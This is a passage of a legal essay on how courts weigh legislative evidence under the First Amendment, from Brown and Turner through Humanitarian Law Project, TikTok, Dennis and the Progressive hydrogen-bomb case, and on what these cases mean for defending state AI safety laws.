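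The majority dismissed Breyer's lists of articles in a footnote because most of the research was outside the record and he admitted that he could not say whether the studies on his side were right. Both objections are fair. Opposing lawyers had no chance to question the researchers behind the articles Breyer found himself, and the number of articles is little evidence of their quality.

Breyer's argument about deference was harder to dismiss. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a law against supporting terrorist groups but still deferred to the government's national security judgments. Scalia's opinion does not discuss that case, so *Brown* does not explain why strict scrutiny allowed deference on terrorism but not on child psychology.

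### Whether the Court asked for too much

Scholars have continued to dispute *Brown*'s standard. According to *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*, the Court had never used the phrase "direct causal link" in a free speech case before Scalia used it to describe what California could not show. A year later, in *United States v. Alvarez*, four justices wrote that a restriction must have such a link to the injury it is supposed to prevent. That case concerned a federal law against lying about military medals, and the article questions whether an empirical test makes sense for an injury as intangible as damage to a medal's reputation.

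*Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court* suggests that the majority set the bar for social science "perhaps too high." It also finds an apparent inconsistency in Scalia's opinions. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), he accepted that there can be little empirical evidence on whether broadcast profanity harms children, since nobody could run a controlled study that exposed some children to it for years. But that part of *Fox* concerned whether an agency had explained a change of policy, which is a much easier test to meet. The article also urges researchers to explain to legislators when social science can settle such questions, and to abandon studies that reveal little about the real world.

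Smith and Fallow, who represented the industry in *Brown*, think courts should also require real proof when they review commercial speech rules under intermediate scrutiny. They note that courts accept studies, anecdotes, history and even "simple common sense" in these cases, and they object that common sense can be prejudice. For example, a federal appeals court upheld a ban on alcohol advertising in college newspapers and other student media largely on intuition.

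Their proposal matters more for AI safety laws than the dispute about strict scrutiny, because states' best chance is probably to avoid that test. Post, who supported the industry in a brief to the Court, repeats in *Sex, Lies, and Videogames* the law school saying that strict scrutiny is "strict in theory, fatal in fact." If judges demanded *Brown*'s kind of proof under intermediate scrutiny as well, a state would gain much less from showing that the easier test applies.

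California's evidence was weak because researchers had not measured serious aggression or compared games with television as thoroughly as they could have, and the comparisons they had made often hurt the state's case. The critics of *Brown* have a good point about harms that no one can ethically produce in an experiment, but ethical limits did not cause these weaknesses.

### Earlier records that fell short

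Congress had lost similar cases when it restricted speech to protect children. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Court struck down a ban on indecent commercial telephone messages. The government argued that only a ban would keep minors from hearing them. The FCC had developed less restrictive safeguards, such as access codes and payment by credit card, but the congressional record contained no evidence of how well they worked.

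*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) concerned a federal law that made it a crime to send or display indecent material online where minors could see it. The Court was not persuaded that the law was narrowly tailored, partly because Congress had made no detailed findings and held no hearings on the particular problems these provisions raised.

In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court considered a rule that required cable companies to block channels showing mainly sexual programs completely or limit them to late-night hours. The channels' pictures or sound sometimes leaked through the scrambling into the homes of nonsubscribers. The government had little evidence of how often children saw or heard anything, and parents could already ask for the channels to be blocked. Scalia took *Brown*'s requirement of an "actual problem" from this decision, along with the rule that the government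 bears the risk of uncertainty.

Congress could have supplied much of the evidence missing in *Sable* and *Playboy* by testing the access codes or surveying cable customers. Such practical facts about how a system works are easier to establish than a game's effect on a child's character. For an AI safety law, the equivalent would be evidence of what companies already do voluntarily and where it falls short. A legislature can collect that evidence without resolving how likely a catastrophe is.

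### Studies of social media and minors

Recent laws on children's use of social media face the same problem as the law in *Brown*, because much of the research on social media and mental health is also correlational. In *NetChoice v. Reyes* (2024), a federal trial judge blocked a Utah law that required social media companies to check users' ages and turn off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for minors. He concluded that the law was content-based, so he applied strict scrutiny. Utah relied on the U.S. Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on social media and young people's mental health. The judge found the advisory more nuanced than the state claimed, and he saw no evidence of a clear causal relationship. He also faulted the law for leaving the same features available to minors on other kinds of websites, a gap much like the one for cartoons in *Brown*.

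Florida did better in November 2025, when the Eleventh Circuit let it enforce its law during an appeal. The law keeps children under 14 off certain platforms, defined partly by features such as endless scrolling. Two of the three judges thought the law was probably content-neutral and would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, so Florida did not need the proof of causation that Utah had lacked. The science had changed little in the fourteen months between the rulings, so the level of scrutiny probably explains more of the difference in outcome than the studies do.

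### What Chiles v. Salazar says about proof

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 2019 Colorado law that bars licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only conversation, argued that the law restricted what she could say to clients. Colorado said it had acted on "mounting evidence" that such therapy is "associated with" depression, anxiety and suicide attempts, but an association is a correlation, and the Court had found correlation insufficient in *Brown*.

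The lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and applied rational basis review. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that they were wrong. As applied to Chiles, the law restricted speech based on viewpoint, because it let her support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. Justice Neil Gorsuch put the burden of proof on the government, as strict scrutiny requires, and quoted *Brown* on how rarely a restriction passes. He added that viewpoint discrimination is an especially serious form of content regulation and that governments must nearly always abstain from it.

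The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the stricter test, without deciding whether Colorado's evidence was good enough. *Chiles* therefore leaves open whether a professional consensus can prove harm, but establishes that one will not get a state an easier test. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, stressed that Colorado and 25 other states had relied on the medical profession's broad agreement that the therapy is ineffective and harmful, as SCOTUSblog reports. At oral argument, Alito had brought up *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the Court relied on medical opinion to uphold forced sterilization.

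An American Constitution Society article (2026) argues that Colorado is still well placed to satisfy strict scrutiny, because robust medical evidence shows that the therapy does not work and causes psychological harm. When the case returned to the Tenth Circuit (2026), one judge doubted that more fact-finding would help, since any scientific support for Colorado would probably have emerged already in such a well-known case. The judge also cited *Brown* and asked why the law exempts clergy and other unlicensed people, whom much of the literature condemning the therapy is about. Colorado can answer the doubt about its science with better studies, but it would also need a good reason for the exemption, and evidence that the therapy is harmful would make the exemption harder to explain.

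## State legislatures, and evidence added after a law passes

In *Turner*, the Court deferred to Congress, but the AI safety laws that developers are most likely to challenge come from states. The Court did not settle in *Brown* whether a state with a content-neutral law is entitled to the same deference. Kennedy's two reasons for deferring, Congress's ability to gather facts and its authority to legislate, apply only partly to states.

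### Whether the reasons fit a state

A state legislature can hold hearings, hire staff and commission studies, while a judge mostly depends on what the parties file. On that basis, state legislatures have much the same claim to deference as Congress. But they vary widely: California's meets for most of the year and has a large professional staff, while Texas's regular session lasts at most 140 days every two years.

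How easily a state legislature can gather evidence also depends on the subject. California legislators can easily learn how AI companies run their safety programs, since several of the largest companies have their headquarters in the state. They will find it harder to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because some of that knowledge is classified and companies hold much of the rest.

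Constitutional authority is a weaker argument for a state legislature than for Congress, because only Congress is an equal branch of the same government as the federal courts. The Fourteenth Amendment also lets federal courts hold states to constitutional limits.

States have their own claim to respect from courts because the Constitution leaves them the general power to protect health and safety. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state may "serve as a laboratory" for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. That reasoning doesn't fit AI safety laws well, because a developer usually releases the same model everywhere and California's rules therefore affect people in other states.

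Some lower courts have extended *Turner* to states without much discussion. In *Kachalsky v. County of Westchester* (2012), a case on gun permits, the federal appeals court that covers New York quoted *Turner*'s test but replaced "Congress" with "New York". The Supreme Court ended that approach to gun laws in 2022, though it said such deference can be appropriate elsewhere.

### How the Court has treated state and local records

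The clearest limit on deference to a state comes from a criminal case against a newspaper publisher. In 1975 the *Virginian Pilot* accurately reported that a state commission was investigating a judge, whom it identified. Virginia law made it a crime to disclose the commission's proceedings, and a trial court fined the publisher $500 after hearing one witness, the paper's managing editor. Virginia's highest court admitted that the record contained no facts showing a danger. It still upheld the conviction because it read the law as reflecting the legislature's finding of a clear and present danger to the administration of justice.

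In *Landmark Communications, Inc. v. Virginia* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that deference to a legislative finding "cannot limit judicial inquiry when First Amendment rights are at ..." because legislatures could otherwise define the scope of free speech. Virginia had offered little more than "assertion and conjecture" that its system needed criminal penalties for outsiders, and more than 40 states with similar commissions operated without such penalties.

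An AI developer could try the same comparison with the many states that have no frontier AI law. This comparison would prove less, because a safety framework that a company publishes for California is available to everyone, including people in those states.

Los Angeles did much better with a thin record. In 1977 its planning department studied the effects of adult businesses. The main evidence was a police report on crime in Hollywood, which had the most adult businesses. The report found that between 1965 and 1975 robberies rose three times as fast there as in the city as a whole, and prostitution rose 15 times as fast. The department's own reports on property values were inconclusive. The city first required adult businesses to be at least 1,000 feet apart. In 1983 it also banned more than one in the same building, and it counted a bookstore with video booths as two businesses. Two such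 stores later sued, and they had a good argument because the study had never compared combined stores with separate ones.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Alameda Books, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that the study was enough to keep the city from losing without a trial. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, said a city may rely on any evidence it reasonably believes is relevant. It cannot use "shoddy data or reasoning," but it does not have to rule out every other explanation for the data. Los Angeles also did not have to prove that the ban would reduce crime, because a city that tries a new solution cannot already have data on how well it works.

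O'Connor cited *Turner* for the view that a city council can gather and evaluate data on local problems better than judges can. Kennedy, the fifth vote, agreed that the council "knows the streets of Los Angeles better than we do." But he wanted the city to have a sound theory of how the ban would reduce crime without substantially reducing speech, and he warned that the stores might still disprove the city's assumptions at trial.

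*Alameda* shows that a government below Congress can receive *Turner*'s deference. A state would find it hard to claim local knowledge of catastrophic AI risk, because the problem is not local. O'Connor's point about new solutions fits AI safety laws much better, since no state had required developers to publish safety frameworks before California did in 2025.

The Los Angeles study was six years old when the city passed the 1983 ban, about as old as the antenna-switch evidence that O'Connor had called outdated in *Turner*. In *Alameda*, she did not discuss why she treated the two differently. A likely explanation is that crime patterns change more slowly than electronics. AI changes at a pace closer to that of electronics.

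Massachusetts lost even though it had more experience with the problem it was regulating. In 2007 it barred most people from standing on public sidewalks within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance or driveway, after police and other witnesses told legislators that an earlier rule was hard to enforce. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), all nine justices voted to strike the law down. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, accepted that the law was content-neutral and that the state had real interests in safety and access to the clinics. But he found that the state had not seriously tried less restrictive tools, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors under existing laws, and could not identify a single such prosecution in at least 17 years. The evidence also showed crowding mainly at one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings, while the law applied statewide.

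Texas successfully defended a law with much less evidence. H.B. 1181, passed in 2023, requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Its sponsors said they were concerned that pornography is addictive, affects the developing brain and leads to risky sexual behavior. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny without reviewing any studies on those claims. Courts had already recognized the state's interest in shielding children, and the dissenters agreed that the harm was beyond doubt.

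Justice Clarence Thomas addressed whether the law was workable by noting that online gambling services, alcohol and tobacco sellers, and car rental companies already checked ages in the same ways. The challengers proposed that Texas encourage parents to install filtering software instead. Thomas replied that even if filters worked better, intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive method.

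That answer is hard to reconcile with *McCullen*, where the state had to show that less restrictive measures would fail. The best explanation may be that Massachusetts closed off sidewalks, where speech has especially strong protection, while the majority in *Paxton* saw the burden on adults as modest and incidental. A state defending an AI safety law would be safer preparing to meet the *McCullen* standard, with evidence of what existing laws have failed to do. It also should not expect judges to assume the danger exists, as they did in *Paxton*, because experts still disagree about catastrophic AI risk.

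### When courts check the facts themselves

A court can doubt a legislative finding and still uphold the law if the standard of review is lenient enough. Justice Thomas recalled in *Paxton* that the justices in *Ginsberg* had thought it "very doubtful" that New York's finding about sexual magazines and minors expressed an accepted scientific fact. He wrote that the Court could not have set that doubt aside so easily under strict scrutiny.

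In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court upheld a law even though it concluded that some of the legislative findings were wrong. Congress had banned one method of second-trimester abortion. It found that no medical school taught the method and that doctors agreed it was never medically necessary. Evidence at trial contradicted both findings. Justice Kennedy wrote that the Court has "an independent constitutional duty to review factual findings where constitutional rights are at stake." The Court still upheld the ban because doctors disagreed about whether the ban would endanger women's health, other methods remained available, and legislatures may act when medical evidence is uncertain.

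Kennedy in effect replaced a false claim of consensus with an accurate statement that experts disagreed, and the law survived on that basis. The same correction would have defeated the law in *Brown*. Legislators who overstate scientific agreement therefore take a risk for little benefit, because an honest account of the disagreement may be enough under a lenient test, and a judge applying a strict one will probably discover the disagreement anyway.

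In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court examined a Texas law that required abortion doctors to have admitting privileges at a hospital within 30 miles and clinics to meet the standards for surgical centers. An appeals court had said judges should not weigh the evidence for the law's medical benefits. Justice Stephen Breyer disagreed and noted that the Texas statute contained no findings. He relied heavily on the trial judge's findings from expert testimony. Texas could not name one woman who would have received better treatment because of the privileges rule, and the number of clinics had fallen from about 40 to about 20 as the rule took effect.

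These cases depended on a constitutional right to abortion. Roberts, who cast the deciding vote in a similar case in 2020, declined to weigh a law's benefits against its burdens as Breyer had. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court overruled the decisions that recognized the right, and abortion laws now face rational basis review. A lawyer can no longer rely on *Whole Woman's Health* for its balancing test. But Kennedy's sentence in *Carhart* refers to constitutional rights generally, and a company challenging a speech law can cite *Landmark* for the same duty.

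### Whether legislatures deserve deference on facts

In *Rethinking Judicial Deference to Legislative Fact-Finding* (2009), Caitlin Borgmann argues that courts should independently review the facts behind laws that restrict individual rights. Legislatures have good tools for gathering facts, but legislators who have already settled on a policy have little reason to use them well, especially if the law burdens an unpopular group. A trial judge, by contrast, has to hear both sides, let lawyers question the witnesses, and explain the result.

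In *Constitutional Law in an Age of Alternative Facts* (2018), Allison Orr Larsen wants courts to resist blanket requests for deference because interest groups can easily produce authoritative-looking support for a false claim. But she does not assume that judges are reliable either. In *Confronting Supreme Court Fact Finding* (2012), she criticized justices for doing their own factual research, which the parties have no chance to test. Breyer's search for video game studies in *Brown* is an example.

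In *Legislative Record Review* (2001), William Buzbee and Robert Schapiro objected that judges were treating Congress like an agency or a lower court. The Supreme Court had by then struck down several federal civil rights provisions, partly because Congress had compiled too little evidence. Buzbee and Schapiro argued that legislators learn from constituents and past bills as well as from hearings, so a formal record captures only some of what they know, and that they reach decisions by compromise.

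Borgmann is more persuasive about facts that someone can check, such as whether medical schools teach a procedure. A false statement about such a fact deserves no deference. The case for deference is stronger for predictions. If nobody can yet know how much damage an AI model might do, a judge who demands proof is also making a choice under uncertainty, and voters cannot remove a federal judge who chooses badly.

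### What a state can add later

The legislative record closes when a law passes, but a state can usually present more evidence in court. In *Turner*, the U.S. Supreme Court looked first at what Congress had known and then at the evidence gathered on remand, which it treated as confirmation that Congress had been reasonable. The record before Congress was already substantial, so the case does not show that later evidence could justify a law that legislators had passed with little evidence.

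Under O'Connor's opinion in *Alameda*, the city first offers evidence that fairly supports its reasoning. The challenger can then show that the evidence does not support that reasoning, or produce evidence that contradicts the city's facts. If the challenger succeeds, the city can add more evidence.

Los Angeles also wanted to use a report from an older North Carolina case on unsanitary conditions in video booths. The stores objected that the city could not prove it had examined that report before passing the 1983 ban. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether this mattered, because the city's own study was sufficient.

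Some states keep few records of how they pass laws. Missouri did not preserve legislative history when it limited campaign contributions. In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), the Court accepted a sworn statement from a state senator who had led the relevant committee, along with newspaper reports of scandals. The senator gave his statement for the lawsuit, but he described what had worried legislators when they acted.

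For an AI safety law, later evidence could include expert declarations, an incident after the law passes, or company documents that the state obtains through discovery, when each side can demand the other's records. Judges may add recent facts too. In *Paxton*, Thomas cited a 2024 survey in which 95 percent of American teenagers had access to a smartphone, although Texas had passed its law in 2023. He used the figure to explain why cases about the early internet did not govern this one, not to prove that Texas had enough evidence.

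A state has much less freedom to change its purpose. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), Virginia defended the Virginia Military Institute's men-only admissions policy as a way to offer students a variety of colleges. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg found no persuasive evidence that the state had kept women out for that reason, and wrote that a justification must be "genuine, not hypothesized or invented *post hoc* in response to litigation." That was a sex discrimination case, but the Court repeated the rule in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), a First Amendment case about a football coach who prayed on the field. In *Edenfield*, the Court had also said that a court reviewing a commercial speech rule may not replace the state's stated interests with others.

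These rules are consistent if the new evidence concerns the original harm. A state that passed a law in 2025 to reduce catastrophic risk could use a test from 2026 to show that the risk is real. It would have more trouble if its lawyers argued for the first time in court that the law was meant to help customers compare products. If the legislature left out findings, the lawyers would have more freedom to describe the law's purpose, but the judge would have no findings to defer to, as happened to Texas in *Whole Woman's Health*.

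### How little time an injunction allows

The right to add evidence helps a state only if the state has time to use it. The government in *Turner* had 18 months. The pornography industry sued over H.B. 1181 in early August 2023, and a federal judge blocked the law on August 31, the day before it was due to take effect.

Under the federal rules, a party opposing a motion must normally serve its declarations at least seven days before the hearing, though judges can change the schedule and the parties often agree to a longer one. The parties usually cannot begin discovery until they have met to plan the case. A state defending an AI safety law may therefore have to oppose a preliminary injunction without seeing any of the developer's internal documents.

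The Supreme Court acknowledged in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that the evidence at the preliminary injunction stage is "less complete than in a trial on the merits," and many courts will consider reports and articles at that stage that they might exclude at trial. This helps a state that has already collected them. Legislative staff could ask experts for signed statements while a bill is pending, so that the legislature can consider the evidence and the state's lawyers can file it in the first week of a lawsuit.

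An early record can also last much longer than anyone intends. *Paxton* reached the U.S. Supreme Court on appeal from a preliminary injunction, without a trial. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the justices reviewed an injunction against a federal law on internet pornography using factual findings from 1999, when two in five American households had internet access at home. They left the law blocked and sent the case back for trial, partly so that the lower court could update the facts. If a judge decided an AI case in December 2026 on findings of the same age, about five years, the evidence would predate the release of ChatGPT.

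## Laws against harms that have not yet happened

A state that passes a law against catastrophic harm from AI will have to defend it in court before any such catastrophe occurs. The state will therefore have no example of the catastrophe to present as evidence, and it will never have one if the law works.

Governments license nuclear reactors and inspect dams without waiting for a failure. A preventive law that burdens speech needs more evidence, though under *Turner* reasonable predictions can be enough if the law is content-neutral. In two cases involving foreign enemies, the Supreme Court also accepted "informed judgment" about a future threat where it might have asked for firmer proof.

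### Expert advice for terrorist groups

In 1996 Congress made it a crime to give "material support" to foreign groups that the executive branch designates as terrorist organizations. The ban covers money, weapons, training, expert advice, personnel and services. Several American citizens and associations wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a designated group fighting the Turkish government, how to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations for relief. They also wanted to advocate for Kurds in Turkey and for Tamils in Sri Lanka, where the Tamil Tigers were also a designated group. They challenged the law in court before anyone had prosecuted them.

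In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the plaintiffs. Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that the law regulated their speech based on its content, because they could share general knowledge with the PKK but not a "specific skill" or specialized advice. He therefore rejected intermediate scrutiny as too lenient and applied a stricter test, which he did not name. Justice Stephen Breyer later described it in *Brown* as strict scrutiny.

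Both sides accepted that fighting terrorism was an interest of the highest order, but they disputed the factual question of whether help with a group's peaceful work also furthers its violence. The government relied mainly on a legislative finding and an affidavit.

Congress declared in the finding that these groups are so tainted by their crimes that "any contribution to such an organization facilitates that conduct." The plaintiffs read "contribution" to mean money. Roberts disagreed, partly because the same Act had repealed an exception for humanitarian assistance, which suggested that Congress had considered and rejected the case for peaceful aid.

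In the affidavit, Kenneth McKune, a State Department official, stated that the PKK's insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people and that the Tigers had killed 100 with a truck bomb in Colombo in 1996. He also stated that terrorist organizations kept no "firewalls" between their charitable and violent work, that some had spent charitable donations on arms, and that the UN had closed a refugee camp in northern Iraq after the PKK took control of it. McKune concluded that any material support was highly likely to end up helping a group's terrorism, whatever the donor intended.

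McKune had written about funds and goods, and nothing in this evidence showed that lessons in international law had ever helped a terrorist group commit violence. In his dissent, Breyer wrote that the government had offered "no empirical information that might convincingly support this claim." Money is fungible, so a donation for a clinic frees other money for weapons, but he could not see how a class on petitioning the UN would free any resources for violence. Roberts suggested that the PKK might use peace talks to buy time for new attacks, and Breyer objected that neither Congress nor the government had made that argument. The only evidence for it was a book the government had not cited, about the PKK's return to fighting after an earlier pause.

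Roberts replied that demanding such detail would be "dangerous." The law was preventive because it punished help that makes attacks more likely, and the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle." He wrote that conclusions in this field often have to rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence."

Breyer had the better argument about the evidence. The finding was broad enough to cover the classes the plaintiffs wanted to teach, but it was a conclusion, and the affidavit supported it mostly for money and goods. The government could not prove that the finding held for teaching, and it won because the Court deferred to its judgment on that point. Fiss (2012) treats the decision as a threat to the constitutional order because it curtails free speech in the name of fighting terrorism.

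The Court limited its ruling. The law left people free to praise the PKK, join it or lobby for its goals independently, and it exempted medicine and religious materials. Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could ban independent speech or apply the same prohibition to domestic organizations.

### TikTok and a threat that might not have materialized

In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app's American operation. Otherwise, companies that distributed or hosted the app in the United States would face large penalties. The government feared that China would use ByteDance to collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users, and then track federal employees, blackmail people or spy on businesses.

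In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the federal law banning TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court ruled without dissent, a week after oral argument. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about data was unrelated to what anyone said on TikTok.

The government had good evidence for most of its reasoning. A House committee report described the data TikTok collected, including users' locations and private messages. It also described the Chinese laws that require companies to assist with intelligence work. A draft agreement between ByteDance and the government listed "keystroke patterns and rhythms" among the data. If users gave the app access to their contacts, it could also collect information about people who had never used TikTok. The record also showed that China had spent years assembling data about Americans.

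The government did not establish that China had ever obtained American users' data through ByteDance. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to try, because it had better ways to get the same information. The Court answered that even if China had not yet obtained the data this way, Congress could reasonably infer that it might. It quoted *Turner* on predictions and *Humanitarian Law Project* on "informed judgment."

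This required a smaller inference than *Humanitarian Law Project* did. The government had shown that China had the means and legal power to get the data and a history of similar conduct, so the only open question was whether it would act. A state could try to build a similar case about AI, with separate evidence of what models can do, who would want to misuse them, and whether existing safeguards would stop them.

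The legislative record also helped the law avoid strict scrutiny. The government's second reason for the law was that China might secretly manipulate which videos Americans saw. TikTok argued that this reason concerned content and required strict scrutiny. The Court did not decide that question, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. The House report focused "overwhelmingly" on data collection, and apparently no legislator had disputed that risk. If the report had focused on propaganda, the government might have had to satisfy strict scrutiny, although the appeals court had assumed that test applied and still upheld the law.

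The government had also submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the Court did not use it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, approved of that decision because a party normally has a chance to show that the evidence against it is false. State officials who learn about a dangerous AI capability in a confidential briefing may therefore need a public source for the same fact.

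### How far the deference depends on national security

In *Humanitarian Law Project*, one practical reason Roberts gave for deference was that most federal judges do not begin the day with briefings on new threats to the country. That reason hardly applies to a state, because most state legislators do not get such briefings either. A state can still argue that AI, like terrorism, is an evolving threat about which information is hard to get, but it cannot claim to have the intelligence agencies' information.

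The Constitution also assigns foreign affairs and national defense mainly to the federal government. California is therefore not in charge of national security, even though the risk that a model built there will help someone make a pathogen may be a national security problem.

The Court also gave weight to agreement between Congress and the executive. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the State Department's affidavit supported Congress's finding, and the Court deferred to both. Congress passed the TikTok law by votes of 352 to 65 and 79 to 18, after executive branch officials had negotiated with ByteDance for two years and found its proposals inadequate.

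By contrast, the executive lost in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), where it acted without clear support from Congress. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court refused, and several justices noted that Congress had not authorized such an order.

Agreement between the branches can be brief, however. The Supreme Court accepted that the threat from TikTok was serious enough to justify closing the app, but the next president allowed it to keep operating. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *TikTok v. Garland* notes that Donald Trump, then about to take office, had asked the Court to delay the ban, and that the opinion did not specifically mention his request. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) describes how TikTok shut down in the United States and then returned almost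 at once. Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days and extended the delay several times.

The federal executive may even oppose a state that is defending an AI safety law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. A developer could cite federal officials' doubts about a state's evidence, as the government cited McKune's affidavit to support Congress.

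*TikTok* is more useful to a state than *Humanitarian Law Project*. In *TikTok*, the Court applied *Turner*'s ordinary standard before it mentioned national security, so a state with a content-neutral law can rely on that part of the reasoning. But the Court emphasized the "inherent narrowness" of its decision, and a state should not expect the additional deference the Court gave on national security.

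### Learned Hand's formula

The idea that a grave threat needs less proof is much older than either case. In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The test at the time allowed punishment only for speech that created a "clear and present danger." This was a problem for the prosecution, the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains, because few if any American Communists were calling for immediate violence.

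Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the appeals court's opinion upholding the convictions, restated the test as whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies as much restriction on speech as is necessary to avoid the danger. He had used similar reasoning three years earlier in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. He wrote there that an owner is negligent for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

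The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the convictions by six votes to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's formula in an opinion for four justices, so the formula never had a majority.

Vinson then gave improbability very little weight. He wrote that even an attempted revolution "doomed from the outset" is an evil Congress may prevent, and he rejected the argument that "success or probability of success is the criterion." The defendants had not attempted a revolution between 1945 and 1948, but he thought it was enough that a disciplined group was ready to act when its leaders told it to. As evidence of danger, he pointed to uprisings in other countries and tense relations with Communist governments. These facts show that the times were frightening, but they are weak evidence of what the eleven defendants were likely to do.

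### Two risks with the same expected harm

The formula's weakness is easier to see with numbers. In this invented example, two activities each cause an expected 100 deaths a year, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster each year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 million |
| Deaths if it happens | 200 | 1 billion |
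| Expected deaths each year | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a speech restriction would eliminate either risk, and everyone agrees it is worth imposing if it saves at least 50 expected lives a year. The formula then justifies the restriction in both cases.

But the state can check its estimate only for Risk A. Over ten years, it should see about five disasters, and if it sees none, the estimate is probably wrong. For Risk B, ten years without a disaster show almost nothing, because that is the expected result whether the annual chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 billion. Yet the decision depends entirely on this chance, which nobody can verify. The restriction is clearly worthwhile at one in 10,000, where the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year, but not at one in 10 billion, where it is a tenth of a death a year.

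The formula can also justify far harsher restrictions for Risk B. Suppose a restriction is so severe that it is worthwhile only if it saves 5,000 expected lives a year. Risk A can never justify it, since even a certain disaster would kill only 200 people. Risk B justifies it if the chance of disaster is at least one in 200,000. If the disaster would kill everyone alive, about 8 billion people, a chance of one in 1.6 million is enough. A government can defend almost any restriction by describing a large enough catastrophe, because a court has no good way to show that the chance is too small to justify the restriction.

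Like Hand's phrase "necessary to avoid the danger," the example also assumes that the restriction works completely. If a law reduces Risk B by only one percent, it saves one expected life a year, not 100. A state would therefore need evidence of the law's effect as well as the size of the danger. For a rare disaster, it could not measure that effect by counting disasters before and after the law.

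### How Brandenburg replaced the formula for advocacy

The Court adopted a much stricter test for advocacy in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had said at a filmed rally that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed at producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

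Under *Brandenburg*, the gravity of a threatened harm no longer makes up for its improbability or delay. A speech that calls for killing a billion people someday has the same protection as one that calls for breaking windows someday. The Court did not overrule *Dennis*, and cited it as one of the decisions that had discredited an older precedent, but the new test excludes Hand's formula from advocacy cases.

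*Brandenburg* has little to do with most AI safety laws, because neither a safety framework nor a list of laboratory steps is advocacy. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, nobody claimed that the plaintiffs were inciting violence, and the Court upheld the ban without requiring an imminent attack. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another court held that *Brandenburg* did not bar a civil suit over a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, a concession AI developers would not make.

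In cases that don't involve advocacy, the usual tests consider the gravity of a harm separately from its probability. In principle, the size of a possible catastrophe does not lower a state's burden of proving that the danger is real. *Humanitarian Law Project* came closer to Learned Hand's formula, which weighs gravity and probability together, because the Court cited the seriousness of terrorism as a reason to accept less concrete evidence.

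### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest case about dangerous technical information began in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources. The Energy Department asked the magazine not to publish the article, and the government sued when the magazine refused. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on March 9 and issued a preliminary injunction later that month.

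The government filed affidavits from senior officials and scientists. The secretary of state predicted that the article would help thermonuclear weapons spread and would "irreparably impair" national security, and the secretary of defense predicted that it would substantially increase the risk of their spread. The magazine answered with affidavits from witnesses who said that scientists already knew Morland's information and anyone could find it in public sources. According to EBSCO, the experts agreed that the information was accurate but disagreed about whether it could injure the United States.

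Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it away from dead ends. People who test AI models now call this kind of help "uplift," meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available tools. Warren had no measurement of uplift, only experts who disagreed about how much work the article would save.

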